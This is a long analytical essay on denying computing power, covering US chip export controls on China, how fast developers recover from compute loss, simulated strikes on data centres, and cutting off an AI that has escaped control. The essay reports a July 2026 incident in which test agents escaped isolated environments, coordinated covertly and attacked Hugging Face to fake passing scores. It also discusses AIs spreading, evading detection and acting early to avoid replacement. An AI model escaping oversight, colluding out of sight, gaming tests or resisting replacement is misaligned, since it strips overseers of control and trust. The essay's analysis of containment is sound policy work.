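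Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

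The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The law firm Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of those chips.

At the 16-bit precision common in training, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that training would take about 160 days. Kimi K3 is much larger and would almost certainly take far longer.

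A company could rent 700 chips in each of ten data centres, but the rule counts data centres as one if they are networked to work as a unit. Training a single model across all ten would require such a network, but each site could answer customers' questions using its own copy of the model. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than everyday use.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This resembles Britain's threat to withhold coal from neutral shipowners. The American threat matters much more to a data centre that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips it wants.

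Prices moved as expected that month. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) puts the rent of a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centres were trying to sell the capacity to Americans instead. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). When chips get cheaper outside China and more expensive inside it, fewer are probably getting in, although a few weeks of prices are thin evidence.

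### Home-made chips, leaner training and distillation

Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* cites a forecast that Chinese factories would make about 390,000 H200-equivalents in 2026 for all designers combined. That is less than half of what the January rule would have let Nvidia and its American rival AMD sell to China. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, got some of its earlier supply from abroad. Galeev and Sastry write that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, may have made millions of AI chips for Huawei despite the controls.

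Chinese developers have also managed with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, trained its R1 model of January 2025 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The American company xAI used almost 90 times as many for Grok 3, released a month later, and the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and the tested version of Grok 3 did not. American companies can also apply DeepSeek's published methods on many more chips, so more efficient training doesn't necessarily close the gap between Chinese and American models.

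Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, which saves some of the compute needed to reach the same level. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this on a large scale with Anthropic's Fable model. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, points out that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the internet is full of text written by Claude and any developer may have trained on some of it. McGuire adds that distillation replaces only part of the training process.

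Smuggling, renting and distillation all depend on American products, so the United States has some chance of cutting them off. China's own chips and better training methods are its nearest equivalents to Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which no blockade could reach. But making those chips still depends on machines and memory that the controls restrict. The Netherlands, for example, does not let ASML sell China the machines that print the finest circuits.

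### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four months on Epoch AI's index.

Kimi K3 did much better on some tests than on others. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks published by its developer, Moonshot. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in an American and British government test of cyberattack skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The governments judged this to be a lag of about six months. When models are improving quickly,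 a short lag can produce a large difference in scores.

The gap in compute is much wider. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, then the two figures for 2026. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing speed, so the two are roughly comparable.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World total | About 20 million |
| Five largest American cloud companies | Over 14 million |
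| OpenAI, including rented chips | 1.7 million |
| China | About 2 million |
| Chinese chip output, 2026 forecast | 0.39 million |
| Sales to China allowed under the January 2026 cap | Up to 0.89 million |

OpenAI alone had almost as much compute as all of China. A company can train a competitive model with a small part of that compute, but it needs far more to run many experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users. The controls are therefore likely to limit the scale of Chinese companies' research and services more than the quality of their best models.

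The November 2026 rule may change this. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. If each new Moonshot model matches what American models could do six months earlier, then with six months between releases the lag grows to 12 months before the next model arrives, and averages nine. With a year between releases, it would grow to 18 months and average 12.

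The added lag would be longer if Moonshot also had to train weaker models, and shorter for China as a whole if other companies released models in the meantime. The forecast may be too gloomy, because a company that opposes a restriction has reason to exaggerate the damage. German industry's forecast was too gloomy before it lost Russian gas. But Moonshot's forecast is consistent with the American claim that the company relied heavily on chips abroad.

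Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's improved defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model a quarter of that size. Z.AI says GLM-5.4 matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

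### Lost time or a stronger industry

McGuire, who favours tighter controls, argues that China is using every available route to stay only six to eight months behind, and is becoming more reliant on American technology as it does so. On this view, the controls have slowed China and limited its scale, and would hold it back further if the United States closed the remaining routes.

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers and Chinese developers a reason to economise. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned in 2025 that the worldwide licensing rule might help create a rival set of AI technology led by China. Chinese developers have since become more competitive. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap fell to 6% from the average of 10–15% that Bloomberg Intelligence had measured over the previous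 year, and attributes part of the progress to more efficient use of compute.

The first reading is much stronger for compute so far. Without controls, Chinese companies might have owned 20% of the world's AI compute, a little above China's share of the world economy. They would then have had 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of 2 million. Even if the controls were responsible for every chip China makes, replacing the missing 2 million would take about five years at the 2026 rate of output. But if the share without controls would have been 12%, the loss would be only 400,000, about one year's output.

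The second reading could still prove right over a decade, since Chinese chip output can grow. It applies mainly to the controls on finished chips, which send Chinese buyers to Huawei. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can supply. Selling H200s to China while withholding the machines would take customers from Huawei but also give Chinese developers the compute the controls were meant to deny.

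The ideal comparison would be with a China that had faced no controls. Epoch AI's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot provide that comparison. A better test will be possible after February 2027, when Chinese developers that rented most of their compute abroad can be compared with those that mainly used chips at home. If releases slow down in the first group but not the second, the loss of compute is the likely cause, provided that both groups face the same defences against distillation.

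China was subsidising its chipmakers well before 2022, including makers of ordinary chips that the United States did not restrict. If Chinese output of AI chips has grown no faster than output of ordinary chips with similar subsidies and demand, the export controls probably did little to speed up AI chip production. A fall in Huawei's orders after January 2026, as H200s became available, would suggest that the earlier ban had been protecting Huawei from competition, unless Beijing was telling companies what to buy.

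## Estimating the delay from a loss of computing power

Export controls have limited how many chips Chinese developers can get. A military strike, sabotage or a government order could take away most of the chips a developer already has. The developer could still run its existing models on its remaining machines, but it would run fewer copies and have less compute for research and training.

The simplest estimate of the delay needs only the size of the loss and the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. A developer that loses nine-tenths of its compute has to wait until its algorithms are ten times as efficient:

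6^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.3 years

A hundredfold cut takes twice as long to make up, about 2.6 years, and a halving takes less than five months.

By then the developer can train a model as good as the one it could have trained before the loss. It is still behind a rival that kept its chips, because the rival's algorithms have improved too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from each improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage to a lead of one to two years. This agrees with the calculation but is only a rough judgement.

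### How fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues used scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms, they compared models within families that share a training method, such as the different sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. These models differ mainly in compute, so the comparison let them estimate how much extra compute improves capability. They attributed the rest of the improvement in the best models to better algorithms and data.

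They had enough data for only three families, and the results differ widely:

| Family used for the estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Time to make up a tenfold cut | Hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| LLaMA | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Average of all three | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20-fold | 9 months | 1.5 years |

With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to a 50-fold gain a year. A developer would make up a tenfold cut in computing power in seven months at the high end of that range, and would never make it up at the low end.

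Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, efficiency grew only about 1.9-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold cut in compute would take 3.6 years to make up. But their largest runs used about a 400,000th of the compute that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, and some improvements appear only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run.

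*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate, 60-fold a year, for reaching a level that other models have already reached. A developer recovering from a loss would be doing this, and could also distil its own old models. At that rate, it would make up a tenfold cut in computing power in about seven months. One reader objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

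A developer forced to use smaller training runs may also lose some of the efficiency it has already gained. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in scale, a tenfold cut from 10²⁵ reduces it from 4 to about 3.1. Davidson thinks such techniques distort measured progress very little, since companies probably measure it every few months, when the scale has hardly changed. That reasoning is less reassuring for a developer whose compute suddenly falls tenfold, because the scale of its training runs changes much more between measurements.

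### Whether research can continue without chips

The simple calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after the loss, and this is its weakest premise. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and the sixfold rate comes from years when the leading developers had more and more compute for those experiments. How much a loss of compute slows research depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments.

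Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the process with this equation:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, human or AI. F combines K and L using the same constant-elasticity formula that Moll and colleagues applied to German gas. The exponent φ (phi) determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. θ (theta) only sets the scale.

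Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity σ from figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an estimate of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

They then measured compute differently, as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even though compute became cheaper. With this measure, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers cannot make up for missing experiments at all.

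The table shows what these estimates imply for a developer that permanently loses nine-tenths of its research compute. It assumes that compute and labour have equal weight in F, that φ and λ are both 1, and that algorithms improved sixfold a year before the loss.

| Elasticity | Pace of research after the cut | Time to make up a tenfold cut | Time with 100 times the research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
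| 2.58 | 46% | 2.8 years | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 32% | 4.1 years | 5 months |
| 0 | 10% | 13 years | 13 years |

Even the most favourable elasticity doubles the simple estimate of 1.3 years, unless the developer also finds more labour.

Neither estimate of the elasticity deserves much confidence. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the estimate near zero depends on how staff numbers moved with prices. They acknowledge that it could be "badly wrong". When they calculated the price of compute in another way, the higher estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value of 1 that separates easy from difficult substitution.

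That version of the equation depends on research compute divided by training compute, so a developer can also get around the shortage of large experiments by accepting training runs a tenth as large. It can then run as many experiments close to the size of its training runs as before. If what it learns on small models is just as useful, its research continues at the old pace and the simple estimate of 1.3 years holds.

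### An AI with much reasoning and few chips

The last column of the table matters most for an AI that does its own research. A system that thinks a hundred times as much makes up the loss in two weeks if reasoning can replace experiments. Otherwise it takes 13 years, because it has no way to test its ideas, however clever they are.

But an AI's reasoning also runs on chips, so a system that loses nine-tenths of its compute loses nine-tenths of both its copies and its experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, with λ at 1, its research then slows to a tenth of its former pace at any elasticity. The system could have a hundred times the labour only if it had become far better at research or needed far less compute to run.

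The elasticity matters again as the system recovers. More efficient algorithms let it run more copies of itself on the same chips, and those copies look for further improvements. Whitfill and Wu ask when this would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which improvement keeps accelerating without new hardware. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion happens if φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. Below 1, it happens only if φ alone is greater than 1. They find that implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

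The delay also depends on how fast the system was improving before the loss. If AI researchers had already sped up algorithmic progress tenfold, cutting its speed to a tenth would only return it to today's rate of sixfold a year. The system would then make up a tenfold cut in computing power in 1.3 years or less.

Later work has made the question more precise but has not answered it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate inputs, and a shortage of any one could slow progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people, but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

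*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools have made engineering work 1.6 times as fast at a leading company, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. One reason it gives is that experiments need compute as well as labour. These figures are one observer's guesses, but they suggest that the elasticity is not very high in practice.

### Simulated strikes on American and Chinese compute

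Some strategists have proposed that the United States and China could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by threatening to attack each other's data centres. One simulation tests how much delay such attacks would cause. It sets a target for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and calculates when each country would reach it with and without an attack. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, and its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States restricts smuggling and renting.

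| Attack | Effect |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of existing compute once | Very little delay, because new data centres soon replace the loss |
| Destroy the leading chip factories | Nearly ten times as much delay at best, but much less once developers have installed most of the chips they need |
| Do both | A similar maximum delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Do both, then destroy 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

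The author estimates that attacks on compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. No simulated attack in the last year before a country would have reached superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

The delays shrink if a government takes over the surviving chips. In the simulation, the government can give 90% of them to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a single attack on both data centres and factories.

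An attack that destroys most computing power may not slow the leading developer if the government gives it most of what survives. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the five largest American cloud companies owned 14 million. If OpenAI used 37% of its computing power to serve customers, as the simulation assumes for the leading developer, it had about 1.1 million left for research and training. An attack that destroyed 90% of the cloud companies' total would leave 1.4 million. If the government gave OpenAI 90% of those, it would have 1.26 million for research and training, more than before the attack.

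Chatbots are the marginal use here, in Olson's sense, so the country gives them up and keeps the research. In practice the surviving chips might be scattered among sites without the fast connections that a large training run needs. Losing most of its commercial AI services would also do the country serious harm, which isn't included in the estimate of the research delay.

### What if nobody rebuilds?

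The simulation also assumes that the country under attack keeps building data centres on its original schedule. Suppose its compute would normally triple every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it. Without the attack, the country would have had nine times its original compute two years later, so the lost chips would amount to only a tenth of that total. If construction stops, the country doesn't recover in this way.

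The next table shows how long the country would take to regain the ability to train a model as capable as before. In one column, algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, while in the other, research slows in proportion to the drop in available compute.

| Share of planned new chips that arrives | Research pace unchanged | Research slows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 5 months |
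| 50% | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 10 months | 18 months |
| None | 15 months | 13 years |

If at least half of the planned chips arrive, the country recovers within eight months, however much research depends on compute. If none arrive, the length of the delay depends on how heavily research relies on compute. A few years is therefore a reasonable upper limit on the delay for a country that keeps rebuilding, but it could be far too low for one that cannot.

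Attacks would frighten off private investors and insurers, as the simulation's author admits, so the government might have to pay for new data centres itself. But an attacker would struggle to keep construction stopped. It would have to hit several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons and strike again whenever new ones opened, much as the Allies had to keep bombing Leuna. If China destroyed the factories in Taiwan that supply the United States, it would also cut off many of its own chips.

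### Evidence from the developers in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

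These statements are compatible if companies use most of their compute to find better algorithms. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. About 32,000 H100 chips could do that in 90 days if they ran at 40% of their top speed. A developer with 1.7 million such chips could lose 90% of them and still train five models of that size at once, though it would have to cut back, mainly on experiments and service to customers. Kaplan's account therefore supports the view that efficiency matters more than the size of any single training run, but it is not evidence that efficiency would keep growing without compute.

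Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. It would be a mistake to shorten the estimated delays sevenfold, because loss also depends on how much compute each model used, and Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not accelerated to the same degree.

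In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

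Continued research would explain much of the difference. If research reduces the compute needed for a training run sixfold each year, six weeks of progress reduces it by about 19%. A run that would have taken 90 days then takes 73, which recovers 17 of the 42 days. Chips waiting for the run to start can also be used for experiments.

The same group expects a much longer delay from restricting research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on such research, so the cap would cut its research compute by about three-quarters. The simple calculation gives a delay of ten months for a cut of that size.

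This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulation of strikes used the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, and the group's own forecasts probably rest on similar assumptions. If that model is wrong about how much research depends on compute, the estimates for strikes, caps and pauses could all be too high or all be too low.

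## Cutting off an AI system that has escaped control

An attacker planning strikes on a country's data centres would know roughly where most of them were. If an AI system escaped human control, the people trying to stop it would first have to find out which computers it was running on. They might then have to switch off machines that their own hospitals, banks and armies relied on.

### What response plans would deny

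*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five "survival dependencies" that a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, robots and production. The AI could survive in one region with only some of these. As long as people kept maintaining the machines, it could probably manage with chips, electricity and a network connection. Robots and factories would matter if it had to do without people.

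Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses into three classes by the damage they would do:

- **Class 0** goes no further than isolating a system or shutting down a single data centre.
- **Class 1** includes shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network.
- **Class 2** means shutting down critical infrastructure such as the power supply. Billions of people could lose medical care, food or water, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control of its future.

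Against an AI that was resisting, governments would escalate through these classes and keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Accidents, such as automated systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, call for automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices plunge.

An AI could also use money to rent chips or hire people. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis therefore propose strict identity checks by cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms. They also suggest publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. Their other emergency measures start with tracing the machines the AI runs on, but they warn that this may be "effectively impossible".

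Even after the AI was contained, any surviving copies could start up again when the power or the network came back. Gruetzemacher notes that replacing the computing and network hardware would remove nearly all doubt about surviving copies, but thinks people would be unlikely to do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

### Last-resort options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take worldwide, quickly and alone.

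The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack.

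Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. American companies and agencies run most root servers for its directory, which translates website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day. But the directory exists for human convenience, and a capable AI might not need it. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and certain groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links.

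The third option is to use other AI systems. One kind would spread across computers and use up their processing capacity so that the rogue AI could not use it. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options, but they do not exist yet. A hunter independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard to control.

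| Measure | What it would deny | Reach | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a data centre | Chips at one site | Local | Loss of the services it runs |
| Identity checks | Rented chips, money, hired help | Wherever companies comply | Delay and less privacy |
| Internet shutdown | Contact between copies, new machines | Wide but incomplete | Disrupted payments, industry and public safety |
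| Hunter AI | Machines the AI has taken over | Possibly global | Risk of losing control of the hunter |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Electronics and power | About 100,000 square km per explosion | Ruined power grids, risk of nuclear war |

Vermeer concludes that none of the global options is likely to be reliable. The study excluded local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so its conclusion applies mainly to an AI that has already spread around the world.

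### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their developer's control began when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems in isolated environments with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to work separately. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

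Many of these agents had been given unsolvable problems. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. The three investigators who reached this conclusion spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records, so their account of the motive is less certain than their message count.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and one team noticed some of this activity later that month. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' channel, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach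 about a week after it happened. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

OpenAI then began stopping the tests and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it could do because the agents depended on computers it controlled. A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* had judged that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust against attempts to shut them down. The July incident supports the first part of that judgement but is weak evidence for the second, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to secure computers of their own.

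### The AI's stock and its suppliers

Germany's stock of ball bearings shrank as its factories used them, but copying a rogue AI's weights, its most important stock, does not use them up. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 minutes.

Running the model is much harder than copying it. Just holding its weights in memory takes 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, while a home computer with 16 gigabytes could hold less than 2% of the weights. Gruetzemacher worries that an AI might store itself in pieces across many consumer devices, but expects it would run very slowly there. The denying side should therefore concentrate on finding large groups of chips, although a smaller model that was still dangerous would need fewer.

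Most suppliers would probably not know whom they were supplying. A cloud company sees an account whose bills are paid, much as an American exporter in 1915 saw an order from Copenhagen for goods that might go on to Germany. Identity checks would make honest customers easy to recognise and others conspicuous, as Britain's navicerts (certificates for approved cargoes) did in shipping, but they would do nothing about stolen computing time.

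Some people might knowingly help the AI, for money or out of sympathy, and a government might shelter it in the hope of using it. A country that left its data centres running would be in the position of the neutral Netherlands. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could deal with a widely distributed AI without either getting other countries to cooperate or violating their sovereignty.

### What it could do with less

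An AI that lost most of its chips would presumably give up its least valuable work first, as states did. If it was running 1,000 copies and lost 90% of them, the remaining 100 could still look for new machines or try to persuade people to help. Its research into better algorithms would suffer more, and might be set back by a year or more. But 100 copies with expert hacking skills could do serious damage within days. Partial denial is therefore better at keeping an AI from becoming more capable than at preventing immediate harm.

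### Spread and detection

People fighting a rogue AI would have to shut down copies faster than it could start new ones, the same kind of race the bombers faced at Leuna. The table shows how hard this would be at three hypothetical growth rates.

| Copies double every | Share to shut down each day to stop growth | Growth in 11 days without detection | Time to recover from losing 99% of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
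| Week | 9% | 3-fold | 7 weeks |
| Day | 50% | 2,000-fold | 7 days |
| 6 hours | 94% | Until it runs out of chips | 40 hours |

Nobody knows how quickly a rogue AI could spread. Copying its file takes minutes, so the limit would be how fast it could get suitable chips. Making chips harder to get would also make detection more manageable. If identity checks slowed the doubling time from a day to a week, investigators would need to find only 9% of the copies each day, instead of half, to keep the number from growing.

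The last column shows why eradication matters so much. Repairs at Leuna slowed after repeated raids, but an AI that had lost 99% of its copies could restart from the remaining 1% with its abilities intact, and it would know more about how people had found it.

Early detection would help more than any of the last-resort options. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when the AI is capable but still depends on a few identifiable machines. During that period, shutting down one data centre might be enough. If the agents in July 2026 had been trying to establish themselves elsewhere, that period could easily have ended within the 11 days that passed.

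### Power and network links

Power is the best resource to cut off if the aim is to stop an AI whose location is known. A data centre stops when it loses its main supply and its backup generators run out of fuel or someone turns them off.

Cutting a data centre's network connections would stop any copy of the AI inside from moving to new machines or coordinating with others. But the data centre can keep running, unlike a steelworks without coal trains, and so could the copy. The first few cuts would also achieve very little, because the internet, like the railway lines between mines and steelworks, has many alternative routes.

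Vermeer points out that after an internet shutdown, the people responding would also have to work without the internet. They would find it very difficult to coordinate the eradication of the AI system unless they had set up separate communications beforehand.

### Whether a deadline would make it act early

An AI might face a deadline, as Japan did with its oil in 1941, if it knew when its developer planned to replace it or when new controls on chips would begin. Gruetzemacher warns that systems expecting to be replaced may take significant risks. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* adds that an AI with goals of its own might also act early if it did not know how to build a successor that shared them, and might flee to protect itself instead.

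Gradual escalation could make this problem worse, since each step would warn the AI that a harsher one was coming and give it time to spread. There is a strong argument for going slowly when the next step is to black out a country. But when it is to shut down a few known data centres, the denying side has little reason to wait and should act at once, without warning.

Gruetzemacher hopes that credible containment measures would deter an AI from trying to seize control. But an AI that expected people to delete it whatever it did would be as hard to deter as Japan's leaders were. Promising to store its weights instead might help and would cost little, but nobody knows whether an AI would believe the promise or care about it.

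### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Chips are not used up the way oil and food are, so stopping new deliveries would not disable a rogue AI in time. Those trying to cut it off would have to find chips that were already running and switch them off.

A government trying to cut off an escaped AI would have to shut down chips that mostly belong to its own economy. Britain lost some trade by blockading Germany, but it did not have to shut down British factories. In a large AI emergency, the government's own citizens would suffer, and after a few days without card payments or reliable hospitals they would put great pressure on it to restore services. Governments that imposed blockades in the past could hope that hunger or a divided cabinet would make the enemy give in. An AI would have no population or cabinet, though hungry civilians seldom made a determined government give in.

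The methods that worked in the past could also be far too slow. Britain took three years to tighten its blockade, whereas a rogue AI might spread within hours, before officials had agreed on what was happening. Officials would therefore have to make most decisions in advance, including who may order a shutdown and on what evidence.

Other differences favour the denying side. Germany made its own nitrates from air and coal, but an AI could not improvise advanced chips from common materials. It would need one of a few dozen specialised factories, along with its staff and suppliers. Blockaded governments could also take supplies from their civilian economies, while a newly escaped AI would have only the machines it had obtained. If people could keep it small for long enough, the shortage of chips would strongly favour them.

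### The case for cutting compute in advance

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather reduce the supply of chips before any AI escapes. One of their proposals is a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. They argue that the computing power needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. In 2025 they cited forecasts that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

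Rival governments could check a halt to chip production fairly easily by watching the factories by satellite and monitoring their electricity use. A halt would also leave fewer chips for a rogue AI to take over. Acting late would be much more intrusive, because once dangerous models could run on ordinary computers, governments might have to monitor millions of homes and offices instead of a few dozen factories.

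This is a strong argument for acting early, but Barnett and colleagues probably overestimate the effect of halting chip production. They suggest it could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on existing chips or on research. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, less than three years of progress would make up for a missing hundredfold increase in compute. A delay of decades would require the lack of new chips to slow research drastically, which is possible but far from certain.

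### The political cost

Critics of such controls fear the power they would give to whoever ran them. Governments already control uranium, and they can do so without monitoring the people who use the electricity it produces. Advocates often compare AI chips to uranium, but the chips are general-purpose machines, and nobody has found a reliable way to block their dangerous uses without inspecting the legitimate ones. An authority that decided who could use the chips, and inspected what they did with them, could use that power against its opponents and might never give it up. The danger is greatest where democratic institutions are already weak.

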